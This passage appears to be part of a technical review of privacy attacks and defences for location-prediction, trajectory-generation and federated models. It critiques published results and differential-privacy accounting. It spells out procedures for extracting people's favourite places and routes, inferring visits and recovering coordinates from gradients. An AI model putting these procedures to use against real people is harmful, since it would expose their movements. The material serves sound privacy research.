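These place recommenders take a user ID along with recent places and times, and return a score for every place in the city, so an attacker can enter someone's ID with an invented history and read the scores. Cai and colleagues consider two attackers. One is a business that the operator allows to query the model, for example to target advertising. The other is an insider at a company that kept its model after deleting the check-ins, perhaps because their retention period had expired.

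### Extracting a favourite place or a route

In the simplest attack, the attacker tries to find the place a person visited most. The attacker chooses 50 places at random and asks the model where the target would go after each one at midday, then averages each place's scores across the 50 answers and lists the places with the highest averages. This works because the models overfit to the places a person visits most. In a small trial with ten users, 32.5% of such queries returned the user's most visited place, although those places made up only 18.7% of the users' data.

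A second attack extracts a route of four places, and the attacker must already know where it started. With 4,556 places there are about 95 billion ways to continue from a given start, far too many to score. The attacker uses *beam search* instead:

1. Query the model with the target's ID and the starting place, and keep the 50 most probable next places.
2. Query the model with each of those 50 partial routes and score every possible extension. A route's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities at each step.
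3. Keep the 50 best routes and repeat until they contain four places.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. A route counted only if it exactly matched a sequence in the target's training data.

| Model and data | Favourite place, first guess | Favourite place, within five guesses | Route, first guess | Route, within five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GETNext, Foursquare | 33.0% | 64.9% | 7.7% | 20.1% |
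| LSTPM, Foursquare | 53.1% | 80.9% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| RNN, Foursquare | 26.3% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| GETNext, Gowalla | 26.9% | 48.1% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| LSTPM, Gowalla | 42.9% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| RNN, Gowalla | 3.2% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Cai and colleagues compare the success rates for favourite places with random guessing, which would be right about 0.04% of the time. This is a weak baseline, because guessing the city's busiest places for every user would do better. But that method seems unlikely to find the favourite place of half the users, as the attack on LSTPM did.

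More accurate models generally leaked more information. However, GETNext was better than LSTPM at predicting where Foursquare users would go next, but revealed fewer of their favourite places.

Hiding the scores would not stop the first attack. Cai and colleagues also ran a version that took a majority vote over only the model's top answer to each query. Its first guess was right about as often as with the full scores, which mainly helped with the second to fifth guesses.

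### Testing whether a visit or trajectory was in the data

The other two are membership inference attacks adapted from the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The attacker trains 64 shadow models with the target record and 64 without it, and so needs similar check-in data as well as access to the model.

An attacker testing for a visit tries to find out whether the training data shows a certain user at a certain place. A recommender needs a history as input, but the attacker has only a name and a place, and doesn't know where the person had been beforehand, or at what time. With an image classifier, the attacker can use the image itself as input.

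The attacker therefore invents histories, querying the model with ten random previous places at each of ten times of day and recording the score for the place in question. For each time, they average the ten scores to reduce the influence of any one invented place. They then keep the highest of the ten averages, because the score should be highest when the invented time is close to the real one. For example, if the model gives a clinic an average probability of 0.1% in the evening but 3% at nine in the morning, the attacker keeps the 3%. They repeat the calculation for every shadow model and use LiRA to compare the results.

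Trajectories are easier to test for membership because the attacker can enter them directly into the model. The model predicts each next place in turn, and the attacker averages its confidence in the places actually visited.

Both attacks clearly beat guessing on all three models and both datasets, and visits were easier to detect than trajectories. Cai and colleagues suspect this is because recommenders learn to predict one place at a time. Another likely reason is that a person may visit the same place on many days, so the "visit" being tested can appear in many training trajectories.

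In their tests of defences, Cai and colleagues measured both attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues recommend. At that rate, the tests show that the models leak, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker could confidently identify one person from a long list.

### Who was most exposed

A visit was easier to detect if few other users had been to the place or there were few check-ins within a kilometre of it. Trajectories were easier to detect if they crossed few others or belonged to people with few check-ins, few distinct places and short trajectories. Cai and colleagues conclude that outliers are most at risk, as in earlier work on images and text. Their filter had already removed the rarest places and users, so the full datasets probably contained people more exposed than anyone they tested.

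Extraction attacks, by contrast, recovered routes most easily from people who visited few distinct places, because the model had fewer options to choose between. They showed no clear pattern for favourite places. Being unusual is evidently not the only risk factor. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) found that next-place predictors memorised people with regular routines most.

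### Early stopping, weight penalties and DP-SGD

Cai and colleagues tested defences only on GETNext with the Foursquare data. An appendix to the full version of *Where Have You Been?* (2023) gives the results for each attack.

The simplest defences are ordinary measures against overfitting. Early stopping ended training after five passes through the data instead of 200. A weight penalty discouraged the large weights that help a model fit individual examples. Both worked well against route extraction, which relies heavily on memorisation, but neither was sufficient against all four attacks. Favourite places were easiest to extract when the model had reached its best fit, before it began to overfit, so stopping training at that point does not prevent this attack.

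DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise during training, reduced the model's top-10 accuracy from 71% to 4.97% at ε = 5 and δ = 0.001. Cai and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD is not applicable to point-of-interest (POI) recommendation.

That ε may not be correct, because the paper's formula does not describe a whole training run. It sets the noise multiplier to

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

which gives 0.76 for these values. This is the classical rule for adding Gaussian noise once, and its proof requires ε to be below 1. It accounts for neither the repeated rounds nor the random batches of DP-SGD, and Cai and colleagues do not mention using an accountant. By contrast, *In Search of Lost Utility* (2020) and *HRNet* (2024), which also train location models with DP-SGD, both calculate the loss over the whole run.

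The true ε depends on the batch size and the length of training. By default, the study trains for 200 passes over about 14,000 trajectories, in batches of 32. If the private run used those settings with random batches, a rough calculation gives an ε between 5 and 6, close to the published value by coincidence. With 20 passes, ε would be between 1 and 2, so the model would have received much more noise than an ε of 5 requires, and the experiment would overstate how much that level of privacy reduces the model's performance. With larger batches and the same number of passes, ε could be well above 5.

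The other parts of the guarantee are weak. A δ of 0.001 is about 14 times the limit of 1/n that Buchholz and colleagues recommend. The average user contributed about 13 training trajectories, so if each trajectory is one training example, a trajectory-level ε of 5 becomes a person-level ε of about 66.

Cai and colleagues give a plausible reason for the collapse. The model has to choose among more than 4,000 places, and two people with the same recent movements may go to different places next. It therefore has to learn each person's habits, from an average of only about 60 check-ins per user. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight in every round, but the model gets information about a particular user only when the batch includes one of their trajectories.

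The conflict between privacy and personalised prediction is partly unavoidable. A model with person-level DP and a small ε cannot learn from someone's check-ins alone that they go to a certain gym on Tuesdays. It could still use a history that the person supplies with each query.

One result on about a thousand users does not rule out DP-SGD for recommenders. Noise usually does less damage when there is more data, and commercial services have far more users. The settings may also have been poor. In their other DP trials, Cai and colleagues clipped gradients at a length of 10, and the noise is proportional to that limit. If most gradients were much shorter, a lower limit would have reduced the noise while changing few gradients.

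### Protecting only chosen places

Cai and colleagues argue that DP-SGD protects more than necessary because it treats all check-ins alike, when a defender may care only about some, such as visits to people's homes. They therefore tested *selective differential privacy*, which covers only items marked as sensitive. Their method, JFT ("just fine-tune twice"), first removes the sensitive items and trains the model normally on the rest, so it can learn general patterns without noise. The developer then restores the sensitive items and continues training with DP-SGD.

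For favourite places, they also tried geo-indistinguishability, replacing each sensitive place in the training data with a nearby one. They ran each method twice, first protecting nearly all the items an attack targets and then a random 30% of them. The table summarises JFT's results.

| Attack | Protecting nearly all items | Protecting a random 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite place | Success falls from 30% to 1%, and accuracy by about 10% | Chosen places well protected at negligible cost; others remain exposed |
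| Route | Good protection | Good protection |
| Visit | Fewer than 20% of members detected at a 10% false-positive rate, with a large loss of accuracy | Accuracy still falls by about 20% |
| Trajectory | Large loss of accuracy | Chosen trajectories well protected at a small cost |

Selective protection therefore worked much better than plain DP-SGD for favourite places and routes. No method could hide visits without degrading the model too much. To hide them all, the developer has to remove so many places in the first phase that the model learns false sequences. If someone went from home to a clinic and then to work, removing the clinic makes it look as though they went straight to work. JFT's second phase also uses DP-SGD, so its stated ε values of 1 and 5 raise the same doubts about how the privacy loss was calculated.

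The results for the 30% depend on which items are chosen. Cai and colleagues picked them at random for convenience and left users' own choices to future work. Real sensitive places are not a random sample, because they include homes and small clinics, which few other users visit. Visits to such places were the easiest to detect, so protecting them could be harder than the trial suggests, or reduce accuracy more.

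Someone also has to decide which places are sensitive. A developer could mark whole categories, such as health facilities and places of worship, but would miss an ordinary flat where one user is having an affair. Users could mark their own places, but many would not bother, and some would overlook visits that become sensitive only later. Their choices would also create a list of places they want to keep private, which the developer would have to protect.

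Removing an item leaves the evidence around it. If the model learns without noise that someone parks beside a cancer centre every third Monday and later stops at a certain pharmacy, an attacker may be able to infer the visit in between. Replacing sensitive places with a blank marker can also leak information, because the model may learn to predict the marker and so reveal when a user is hiding a visit. If only some users hide places, the gaps also set them apart. Cai and colleagues measured whether attackers could recover the protected items themselves, but did not test for these leaks.

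Geo-indistinguishability has a similar weakness. It also reduced the success of favourite-place extraction from 30% to 1%, with slightly lower accuracy than JFT. But an attack counted as successful only if it found the exact place, and the protected model could still predict somewhere within 400 metres of it. Cai and colleagues present this as an advantage because a nearby recommendation is still useful, but it would also help someone trying to find out roughly where a person lives. If the two ε values they used, 0.01 and 0.05, are per metre, the standard form of this noise moves a place by an average of 200 metres and 40 metres respectively, and in parts of New York 40 metres may be only the distance to the next building.

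### Models that locate people indoors

GPS works poorly inside buildings, so indoor location systems often use Wi-Fi. A surveyor records the signal strength of each access point at many known positions, and a model learns from those readings to predict which room or corridor a phone is in. Moghtadaiee, Fathalizadeh and Alishahi tested membership inference on such models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Indoor Location Models* (2024), using data from university and research buildings in Iran, India and Spain.

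The attack uses shadow models and the target's highest output probabilities. In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the target's model type, while in the black-box tests the attacker did not and combined three types of shadow model to compensate. On the Iranian data, knowing the model type made little difference. Against a neural network, the attack was 83% accurate in the white-box tests and 84% accurate in the black-box tests. Across six types of model, accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% in the white-box tests and from 65% to 85% in the black-box tests.

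These results offer little evidence about stolen weights, because even the white-box attack used only the model's output probabilities. The harm to people is also unclear. If a surveyor collected the readings, detecting one in the training data reveals only that the surveyor measured the signal at that spot. Detection would matter more if the operator had collected readings from visitors' phones, as some systems do.

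Moghtadaiee and colleagues defended the location model with PrivSyn, which generates an artificial dataset with a DP guarantee. They trained the model on the artificial readings, so the guarantee carried over to its weights. They tested ε values of 1, 5 and 10. Attacks became less successful at all three values, with the largest drop at ε = 1. The defence weakened the black-box attack more than the white-box one.

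Theory explains only part of that improvement. If half the candidates are members and δ is negligible, DP limits an attack's accuracy to e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The limit is 73% at ε = 1, which is below what the attack achieved on most of the unprotected models. At ε = 5 it is over 99%, too high to explain the improvement at 5 and 10, which is therefore only experimental evidence about this particular attack. Moghtadaiee and colleagues do not report how accurately the protected models located phones, so their trial cannot be compared with the collapse that Cai and colleagues saw. Moghtadaiee and colleagues also found that attacks were less accurate with larger training sets or more access points.

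### Inverting a personalised model

The risk is more direct when a model is adapted to one person. Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen (2021), in *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, studied models that predict where a phone's owner will go next. A company first trains a general model on many people's movements. The phone then trains that model further on its owner's history, which never leaves the device, and lets the company query the adapted model.

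Atrey and colleagues used Wi-Fi logs recorded on a university campus between September and November 2019. They trained a general model on data from 200 students and personalised copies of it for another 100. Personalisation raised the share of correct first predictions from 53% to 61% for buildings, and from 28% to 48% for individual Wi-Fi access points.

Their attack, called *model inversion*, works backwards from an output to an input. The model predicts someone's next building from their last two stops. Suppose the attacker knows where a student is now but not where they were just before. The attacker tries every building as the missing stop, and for each one calculates

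the model's probability for the student's current building × the share of the student's visits that go to the candidate building.

The attacker guesses the candidate with the highest score. If a stop at the gym makes the current building 40% likely, and 10% of the student's visits are to the gym, the gym scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If a stop at the health centre makes the building 60% likely, but only 1% of the student's visits are to the health centre, it scores 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, so the attacker guesses the gym.

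The attacker also has to try different arrival times and lengths of stay. Since people carry their phones continuously, one stop ends roughly when the next begins, so the attacker can calculate some of these values from others. This shortcut reduced the time to attack 100 students from 82 hours to 41 minutes. The missing building was among the attacker's top three guesses about 78% of the time, nearly as often as when the attacker tried every combination.

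Atrey and colleagues compared three attackers. One knew the earlier of the two stops and tried to infer the later one, another knew the later stop and tried to infer the earlier one, and the third knew neither. All three did about equally well, which they interpret as a sign that the attack needs little knowledge. It may also mean that much of the success came from knowing which buildings the student visited most, since students spend most of their time in one place. The attack worked less well without that information, but using a rough estimate instead of the true values reduced the attack's success by only 5–10%. Personalised models that predicted a student's movements more accurately also leaked more at the level of buildings.

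### Sharpened scores as a defence

Pelican, a defence by Atrey and colleagues, makes the model's probabilities less informative. It divides the raw scores by a small number T, which the user chooses, before converting them to probabilities. The order of the places stays the same, so recommendations don't change, but nearly all the probability moves to the top place. If a model gives three places 60%, 30% and 10%, a T of 0.1 changes these to about 99.9%, 0.1% and almost zero.

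Pelican reduced the attack's success by 46–54% in the main comparison and by 75% in the best case. The company's top five guesses then included the right building less than 40% of the time. Atrey and colleagues mainly tested Pelican against the attacker who knew the earlier stop.

An attacker who expects the defence may be able to undo it. In the example, the top place was originally twice as likely as the second, and Pelican raised that ratio to 1,024. An attacker who guesses that T is 0.1 can take the tenth root and recover the original ratio of 2. Pelican relies on the company not knowing T, but T is a single number, so the attacker can try many values. Rounding would destroy some of the information, but the phone has to keep enough precision to rank the places correctly. The reported tests reran the original attack and did not include an attempt to reverse the scaling.

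Pelican would also fail if someone stole the personalised weights, because the thief could remove the step that rescales the scores. DP protects the weights themselves, but Atrey and colleagues point out that existing DP methods apply to models trained on many users. Person-level DP would hide the habits that a personalised model is meant to learn. Pelican allows the whole model to stay on the phone, which is safer but works only for services that do not need to query the model from a server.

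### Language models that predict movements

Some newer predictors use language models. *Can We Predict Your Next Move Without Breaking Your Privacy?* (Soni, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) combines one with federated training and presents the system as privacy-preserving because check-ins stay on users' devices. On Gowalla data, the system's top prediction was right 12.55% of the time, and its design cut memory use by up to 53%. Neither figure measures whether an attacker could recover check-ins from the finished model, and Cai and colleagues' attacks needed only the ability to query a finished model.

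*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) tests differential privacy against privacy attacks across several fine-tuning methods. It covers language models in general, so its results may not apply to a model that has to learn thousands of individual routines. Kouam and colleagues excluded language models from their audit because those applied to mobility had been trained on little or no movement data. That reason does not apply when a company fine-tunes a language model on its customers' check-ins.

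## Attacks and defences tested on models that generate synthetic trajectories

Trajectory generators are trained on real movements and produce artificial ones that planners can study instead. This seems to avoid a problem with next-place predictors, which have to make predictions about real people. Supporters of this approach argue that publishing an artificial trajectory exposes nobody, because it doesn't belong to a real person.

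Few developers have tested that argument. Bouras and colleagues reviewed representative generators and found privacy evaluations of only four, none of which included membership inference. *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues, 2026) attributes developers' confidence to the fact that generators sample at random and many start from pure noise rather than a real record. Neither feature prevents a leak, because a generator that has memorised a rare journey can still produce it from random noise.

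### How the generators work

Most of these generators belong to one of three families.

In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), the generator turns random numbers into trajectories, and the discriminator classifies trajectories as real or generated. The generator is trained using the discriminator's outputs, ideally until the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated trajectories from real ones. Even a generator that never receives a real trajectory therefore learns about real ones through the discriminator.

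A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each real trajectory into a short, partly random list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the trajectory from that list. Training also pushes the numbers towards a standard bell curve, so the developer can make a new trajectory by drawing random numbers from that curve and running only the decoder.

A *diffusion model* generates a trajectory by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. During training, the developer adds noise of varying strength to real trajectories, and the network learns to predict the added noise.

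In all three families, real data can reach the output through the weights, which were fitted to real trajectories. Some generators also take in real information, known as conditional information, each time they produce a trajectory, and this gives real data a second route to the output. DiffTraj, a leading diffusion generator, can take eight facts about a real trip, including its departure time, average speed, and the grid cells where it began and ended. LSTM-TrajGAN takes the whole trajectory, and earlier work found that after too much training it can return this input almost unchanged.

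Buchholz and colleagues found that conditional information reduced one measure of DiffTraj's error by 84% in tests on taxi trips from Porto, which gives developers a strong reason to use it. But DP-SGD does not cover these inputs, so they need a separate defence.

### White-box attacks on four generators

In May 2026, Bouras and colleagues tested how much training data leaks through the weights of four trained generators. They gave the attacker full access to the models and used one simple attack for each model family.

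The attacker of the GANs inputs a trajectory to the discriminator, which returns D, its estimate of the probability that the trajectory is real. The membership score is log(D / (1 − D)). An overfitted discriminator will give higher scores to trajectories from its training data than to other real ones.

Against the diffusion models, the attacker adds noise to a trajectory, has the model predict that noise, and measures the squared error. The attacker repeats this at 50 randomly chosen noise levels and averages the errors. A low average suggests that the trajectory was in the training data.

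| Generator | Family | Training data | Members and non-members tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveSim | GAN | GeoLife GPS trajectories | 7,000 and 2,500 | 0.700 |
| LSTM-TrajGAN | GAN | New York Foursquare check-ins | 2,052 and 1,027 | 0.503 |
| DiffTraj | Diffusion | Chengdu taxi trips | 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.501 |
| Diff-RNTraj | Diffusion | Chengdu taxi trips | 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.495 |

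MoveSim clearly leaked information about its training data, but the attack needs the discriminator, which a developer can delete or keep private while sharing the generator or its output. The result therefore shows what someone could learn by stealing the whole project, but not whether publishing MoveSim's synthetic trajectories would expose anyone.

The other three AUCs are close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing, but they do not establish that those generators are safe, because AUC is an average and a few trajectories could still be very exposed. An attack that identified 3% of members with certainty and guessed about the rest would have an AUC of 0.515. With 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, chance alone can move an AUC by nearly 0.02 in either direction, so the test could easily miss such an attack, which would expose 60 members. Bouras and colleagues did not report the true-positive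 rate at a low false-positive rate, which would have been more informative.

A stronger attack might also identify more members. A straight run along a motorway may be easy to denoise whether or not the model trained on it, so an attack that uses the same threshold for every trajectory may mistake it for a member. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) avoids this problem, but nobody has reported running it on these generators. Averaging over all noise levels may also weaken the attack, because almost nothing of the trajectory remains at the highest levels.

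Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could reveal leaks that theirs missed. *diffGHOST* (2026) describes DiffTraj as vulnerable to privacy attacks and proposes a diffusion generator designed not to memorise its training data. Some trajectories are probably more exposed than others. Kouam and colleagues audited next-place predictors and concluded that memorisation was "neither random nor negligible", and they expect the most memorised trajectories to be the easiest to detect.

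### Detecting the trajectories fed into a generator

LSTM-TrajGAN shows why a generator's training data and its inputs need separate tests. The attack on its training data did no better than guessing, but Cherigui and colleagues could tell with up to 98.5% accuracy which real trajectories someone had fed into it. They call such generators *blurring models* because each output is an altered version of one real input.

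Their attack works as follows:

1. Train a copy of the generator on similar data.
2. Feed some real trajectories into the copy and hold others back.
3. Measure how far each group lies from the copy's output. Trajectories that went in usually have a closer artificial counterpart.
4. Set a threshold halfway between the two groups' average distances.
5. Find the released trajectory closest to the target. If it is nearer than the threshold, conclude that the target was an input.

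On weekly Foursquare check-ins, the attack was 88.3% accurate when it compared only the shapes of routes and 98.5% accurate when it also compared other details of each visit. The fuller comparison was just as accurate when the attacker had no similar data and trained the copy on the released trajectories instead. Accuracy fell to between 82% and 84% when the attacker knew only a quarter of the target's visits. A related generator, exGAN, leaked less on the Foursquare data, but accuracy reached 93% on GeoLife.

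The LSTM-TrajGAN paper had supported its privacy claim with a different test, using a program trained to identify whose trajectory it was given. The program was right 94% of the time on real trajectories but only 46% on artificial ones. Cherigui and colleagues point out that the program had been trained only on real trajectories, so it was bound to do worse on altered ones. When they trained it on artificial trajectories, as an attacker could, its accuracy rose to 76%.

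The membership attack does not apply to generators that start from pure noise, because they take no real inputs for an attacker to detect. Developers who need no conditional information can therefore avoid this attack completely by using such a generator.

### Similarity tests

Some developers check whether synthetic trajectories look too much like real ones. In *M-STAR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran two such tests on a generator that produces a week of hourly locations, starting with a rough version and then adding detail.

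The first test compared each artificial week with real weeks from the training data, scoring similarity by how many edits would turn one sequence into the other. Most scores fell between 0.3 and 0.8, and none reached 1, which would be an exact copy. The paper concludes that the generator captures general patterns without duplicating anyone's movements.

The absence of exact copies is weak evidence of privacy. If a score of 0.8 means that 80% of the sequence needs no editing, a synthetic week could match a real person's in about 134 of its 168 hours. With the same score, those hours might reveal a home, a workplace and a weekly hospital appointment, or they might reveal very little, because many people in the data spent most of the week near home and two strangers in the same grid cell would look alike.

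Luo and colleagues' second test was a form of membership inference. For each synthetic trajectory, they found the most similar real one in the training data and the most similar one in a held-out set. They then used three standard classifiers to predict from similarity measures which match came from the training data. The classifiers' success rates stayed below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and they interpret this as limited leakage.

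This is a weaker test than LiRA. It starts from a synthetic trajectory and looks for real ones nearby, whereas an attacker usually starts from a particular person. It also uses no shadow models, and its overall success rate could be low even if the generator had memorised a few people's trajectories.

### Distance to the nearest real record

Developers of many kinds of synthetic data use a similar measure, *distance to closest record* (DCR). For a record x and a dataset D, *ReMIA* (2026), a paper on testing such generators, defines it as

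DCR(x, D) = the smallest d(x, x′) over all records x′ in D,

where d is a chosen measure of distance. In the version that *ReMIA* describes, the developer computes two distances for each training record, one to the nearest artificial record and one to the nearest record in a held-out set of real data. If significantly more than half of the training records are closer to the artificial data, the test signals a leak.

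The test depends on an average, so it can miss a serious leak that affects few people. For example, a generator trained on 10,000 people might copy the records of 20 exactly and learn only general patterns from the rest. The copying would raise the share of training records that are closer to the artificial data than to the held-out data from about 50% to about 50.1%. Chance variation is roughly one percentage point either way, so the developer would probably see nothing wrong.

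Distance can also miss a leak confined to part of a record. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) tested the measure on tabular data from several kinds of generator, including diffusion models. The measure consistently failed to detect leaks, even when artificial records contained a value that only one real person had, because differences in the other columns kept the records far apart. It also did not show which of two datasets was more vulnerable to membership inference. Distance could miss a leak in movement data in the same way if an artificial week included one person's rare sequence of visits to a remote clinic but otherwise differed from their real week.

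*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) notes that DCR also overstates the risk where real records cluster together, since a synthetic record among them may depend very little on any one person's data. It adds that publishing the distances carries some risk, because they reveal information about the real records.

Poor synthetic data can also look private. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the Spatial Hierarchy*, built a two-stage diffusion generator that first produces a sequence of road segments and then adds GPS points. They measured privacy by the distance from each synthetic trajectory to the closest real one. Adding DP-SGD to the second stage increased that distance, which they took as stronger protection, but it also raised the error in the spatial distribution of Singapore trajectories from 0.0043 to 0.0246. Less realistic trajectories lie further from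 all real ones, so the distance would probably have grown even if the generator still leaked information about some people.

Adding DP-SGD only to the first stage raised the error much less, to 0.0052, and Guo and colleagues present this as a good balance. But the second stage was still trained without noise on the same trajectories. The first stage's guarantee does not cover the second stage's weights, so the finished trajectories have no DP guarantee.

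The attack on LSTM-TrajGAN showed that a short distance can still be useful to an attacker. A long average distance does not mean that everyone is safe.

### What differential privacy costs a generator

In 2025, Buchholz and colleagues measured how much accuracy a generator loses when trained with DP-SGD. They compared three generators with similar designs: DiffTraj, a VAE and a GAN.

The study used the Porto dataset of 1,559,209 taxi trips, resampled to 100 points each, and 69,504 GPS trajectories from the GeoLife dataset in Beijing, with 200 points each. It trained each configuration five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the data. For DP-SGD, it set ε = 10 with one trajectory as the unit of privacy, clipped gradients to a norm of 0.1, and tracked the privacy loss with a modern privacy accountant. It then compared 3,000 synthetic trajectories with 3,000 held-out real ones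 on eleven measures.

The table gives one of these measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the share of artificial and real points in each cell of a 64-by-64 grid of the city. Zero means the two maps match exactly, and higher values mean a worse match. The models with conditional information received DiffTraj's eight facts about real trips in unprotected form.

| Generator | Porto, no DP | Porto, ε = 10 | GeoLife, no DP | GeoLife, ε = 10 |
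|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no real inputs | 0.041 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.404 |
| Diffusion, eight facts | 0.031 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.350 |
| VAE, no real inputs | 0.061 | 0.205 | 0.146 | 0.372 |
| VAE, eight facts | 0.050 | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| GAN, no real inputs | 0.109 | 0.107 | 0.264 | 0.220 |
| GAN, eight facts | 0.114 | 0.084 | 0.251 | 0.148 |

DP-SGD roughly tripled the diffusion model's error on Porto. The synthetic trips still followed the overall shape of the city but no longer showed the road network clearly. Buchholz and colleagues think such data could suit uses that need only rough densities. A planner might use it to learn which districts are busy, but could not use it to study a particular junction.

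Adding DP made the GeoLife results largely unusable. The overlap between the busiest areas on the diffusion model's map and the real ones fell from 0.83 to 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. Buchholz and colleagues attribute the difference between GeoLife and Porto mainly to the amount of data. Porto has more than 20 times as many trajectories, so the noise hides less of what they have in common.

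On GeoLife, raising ε to 50 greatly weakened the guarantee but still left the diffusion model's error at 0.263, more than twice the error without DP. On Porto, halving ε from 10 to 5 raised the error only from 0.105 to 0.108. A developer with a very large dataset may therefore be able to choose a much lower ε with little increase in error. DP-SGD also made training five to ten times slower. For example, DiffTraj with conditional information took about 53 hours to train instead of six.

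For comparison, Buchholz and colleagues ran PrivTrace, an older kind of generator that learns, with DP, how often people move between grid cells. At the same ε, its error was 0.472 on Porto and 0.300 on GeoLife, so most of the neural networks outperformed it on Porto. But these results may understate PrivTrace's performance, since the published code used different settings from those its paper describes.

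These experiments measured accuracy but included no attacks, so they do not show how much DP-SGD reduced an attacker's success. Neither Bouras and colleagues nor Cherigui and colleagues attacked a generator trained with DP-SGD. The main evidence that DP protects these models is still the proof, which in this study covers only single trajectories. That may be enough for a passenger who took one taxi trip in Porto. But the 442 taxis contributed about 3,500 trips each on average, and GeoLife's volunteers, at most 182 people, contributed about 380 trajectories each. For a taxi driver or a typical GeoLife volunteer, the person-level ε is in the thousands, which is too large to guarantee useful protection.

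### Why the GAN did best under DP

Without DP, the diffusion model was the most accurate on Porto and the GAN was generally the worst. With DP, the GAN was the best overall, though the diffusion model without real inputs was about as good on Porto by the measure in the table. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume the generator that performs best without DP will also perform best with it.

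They are unsure why the order changed, but suggest two reasons. They added noise only to the GAN's generator, which has about half as many weights as the other models. The GAN also trained on a different schedule. Without DP, its discriminator needed five updates for every generator update, so the generator received only 20,000 updates, compared with 100,000 with DP. That may help explain why noise seemed to improve the GAN, although training the version without DP for five times as long did not make it perform as well as the other models.

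A more serious problem with the comparison is that the GAN's guarantee is doubtful, because its discriminator was trained without DP. Buchholz and colleagues argue that keeping the discriminator secret is enough, since it plays no part in generating trajectories, but it still influences the generator during training.

The noise in DP-SGD is meant to hide one clipped gradient per batch. But the generator's batches consist of artificial trajectories, whose gradients depend on the discriminator. Removing one real trajectory could change the discriminator and, through it, every gradient in the batch. In a batch of 500, the sum of the clipped gradients could in principle change by up to 1,000 times as much as the noise was meant to hide.

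Standard accounting therefore does not establish an ε of 10 for the GAN. Buchholz and colleagues' own 2024 review found a similar flaw in DP-TrajGAN. The GAN may have outperformed the other models partly because its protection was weaker. The diffusion model and the VAE do not have this problem, because all their gradients were clipped and noised. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much DP reduces utility.

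### Protecting conditional information

Buchholz and colleagues also designed a way to give a generator conditional information with a DP guarantee. It can start from the eight facts or from a whole real trajectory. In the main version, the generator processes a trajectory as follows:

1. A small network compresses the trajectory to eight numbers.
2. The method shrinks the numbers, if necessary, so that their absolute values add up to at most 1.
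3. It adds random Laplace noise to each number, on a scale of 2/ε.
4. Another small network expands the noisy numbers into the form that the generator needs.

Step 2 limits how much replacing one trajectory with another can change the numbers, so the noise in step 3 can hide the replacement. At ε = 10, the noise changes each number by 0.2 on average, or 1.6 across all eight. The noise is therefore usually larger than the information it protects, and the generator learns only a little about the real trip.

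The published ε assumes that the developer uses every available trajectory as an input. If the developer instead picks m of n trajectories at random, the protection is stronger, and ε falls to log(1 + (m/n)(e^ε − 1)). For the 3,000 trajectories that Buchholz and colleagues generated from about 312,000 held-out Porto trips, an ε of 10 becomes about 5.4.

Private conditioning was most useful for models that were difficult to train. With DP-SGD and whole trajectories as inputs, it reduced the diffusion model's error on GeoLife from 0.404 to 0.260 but raised it on Porto from 0.105 to 0.122. The GAN improved on both datasets, but the doubts about its guarantee remain. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that the method mainly stabilises training.

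Without DP-SGD, private conditioning brought no clear benefit at ε = 10. At ε = 20, it reduced another measure of the diffusion model's error by 12% on Porto and 30% on GeoLife, compared with a model that used no real inputs. The privacy guarantee covers only the trajectories used as inputs, so the training data has no formal protection.

Buchholz and colleagues nevertheless suggest that protecting only the inputs, or using no protection, could be a reasonable compromise in some settings, particularly with diffusion models, because it would keep much more detail than DP-SGD does. They note that diffusion models seem to resist membership inference better than GANs but remain vulnerable to it. For trajectories, Bouras and colleagues' AUCs of about 0.50 offer some support for this compromise, but their tests could have missed a small group of highly exposed people.

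## Federated training and satellite image models under test

The models tested so far learned from data that one organisation held in one place. In federated learning, participants share model updates or features instead of data, which appeals to data holders who cannot pool their records. Phone users may refuse to upload months of positions, and Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, note that confidentiality can make collecting satellite and aerial images centrally impractical or even prohibited.

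### Federated averaging

The most common method, federated averaging (FedAvg), works in rounds:

1. A server sends the current weights to the participants, called clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client sends its new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages them, sometimes giving more influence to clients with more data, and starts the next round from the result.

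Suppose one weight is 0.50 and three clients with equal amounts of data return 0.56, 0.47 and 0.53. The new weight is the average, 0.52. The clients have shared no raw data, but the server can calculate that training on the first client's data raised the weight by 0.06, and it can do the same for every other weight in the model.

Federated averaging shares weights by design. Each client sends the server a separate update and receives the shared model. Most studies assume an *honest-but-curious* server, which runs the training correctly but tries to learn what it can from the updates.

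### Recovering a position from an update

An attacker can sometimes recover a client's location from its gradients by simple division. Many networks begin with a layer that multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, called the bias. If the model trains on a single example, the gradient for each weight in that layer equals the bias gradient times that weight's input. Suppose the bias gradient is 0.02, and the gradients for the latitude and longitude weights are 0.010 and −0.024. Dividing these by the bias gradient gives 0.5 and −1.2, which are the client's coordinates on the model's scale.

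With several examples, the same division gives a weighted average of the positions,

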